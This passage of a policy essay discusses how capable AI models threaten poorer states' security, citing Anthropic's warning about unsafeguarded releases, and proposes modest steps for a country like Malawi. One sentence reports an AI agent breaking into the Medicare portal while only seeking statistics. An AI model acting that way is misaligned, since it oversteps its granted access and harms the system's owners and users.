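Those who want poorer states to pay attention now reply that very capable AI will affect these states before they have met their other needs, because attackers can use it against a government without permission. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic sells security products, so it has an interest in the warning, but its own model had by then found thousands of serious flaws. States with old software and few security staff would be easy targets. The Medicare portal was also an old system, and an agent broke into it while only looking for statistics.

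Protecting the trader's mobile payments is one of the more immediate needs, and it now depends partly on what a frontier model can do in Chichewa. The two sides disagree less about this than about slower and less certain dangers, such as the loss of human control over AI or the automation of work that poorer countries hope to export. A poorer state has little chance of preventing these dangers alone, and its officials could reasonably leave most of the technical work to the UN's scientific panel and to richer allies.

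A government with little AI capability can still take some useful, inexpensive steps. It can keep a security inbox that somebody reads every day, give developers the address, and ask them to promise it the notice that Australia now expects. It can also join a regional testing project and send the same diplomat to each session of the Dialogue. For a country of Malawi's size, this might take three or four people, who would spend much of their time on ordinary computer security that the country needs anyway.
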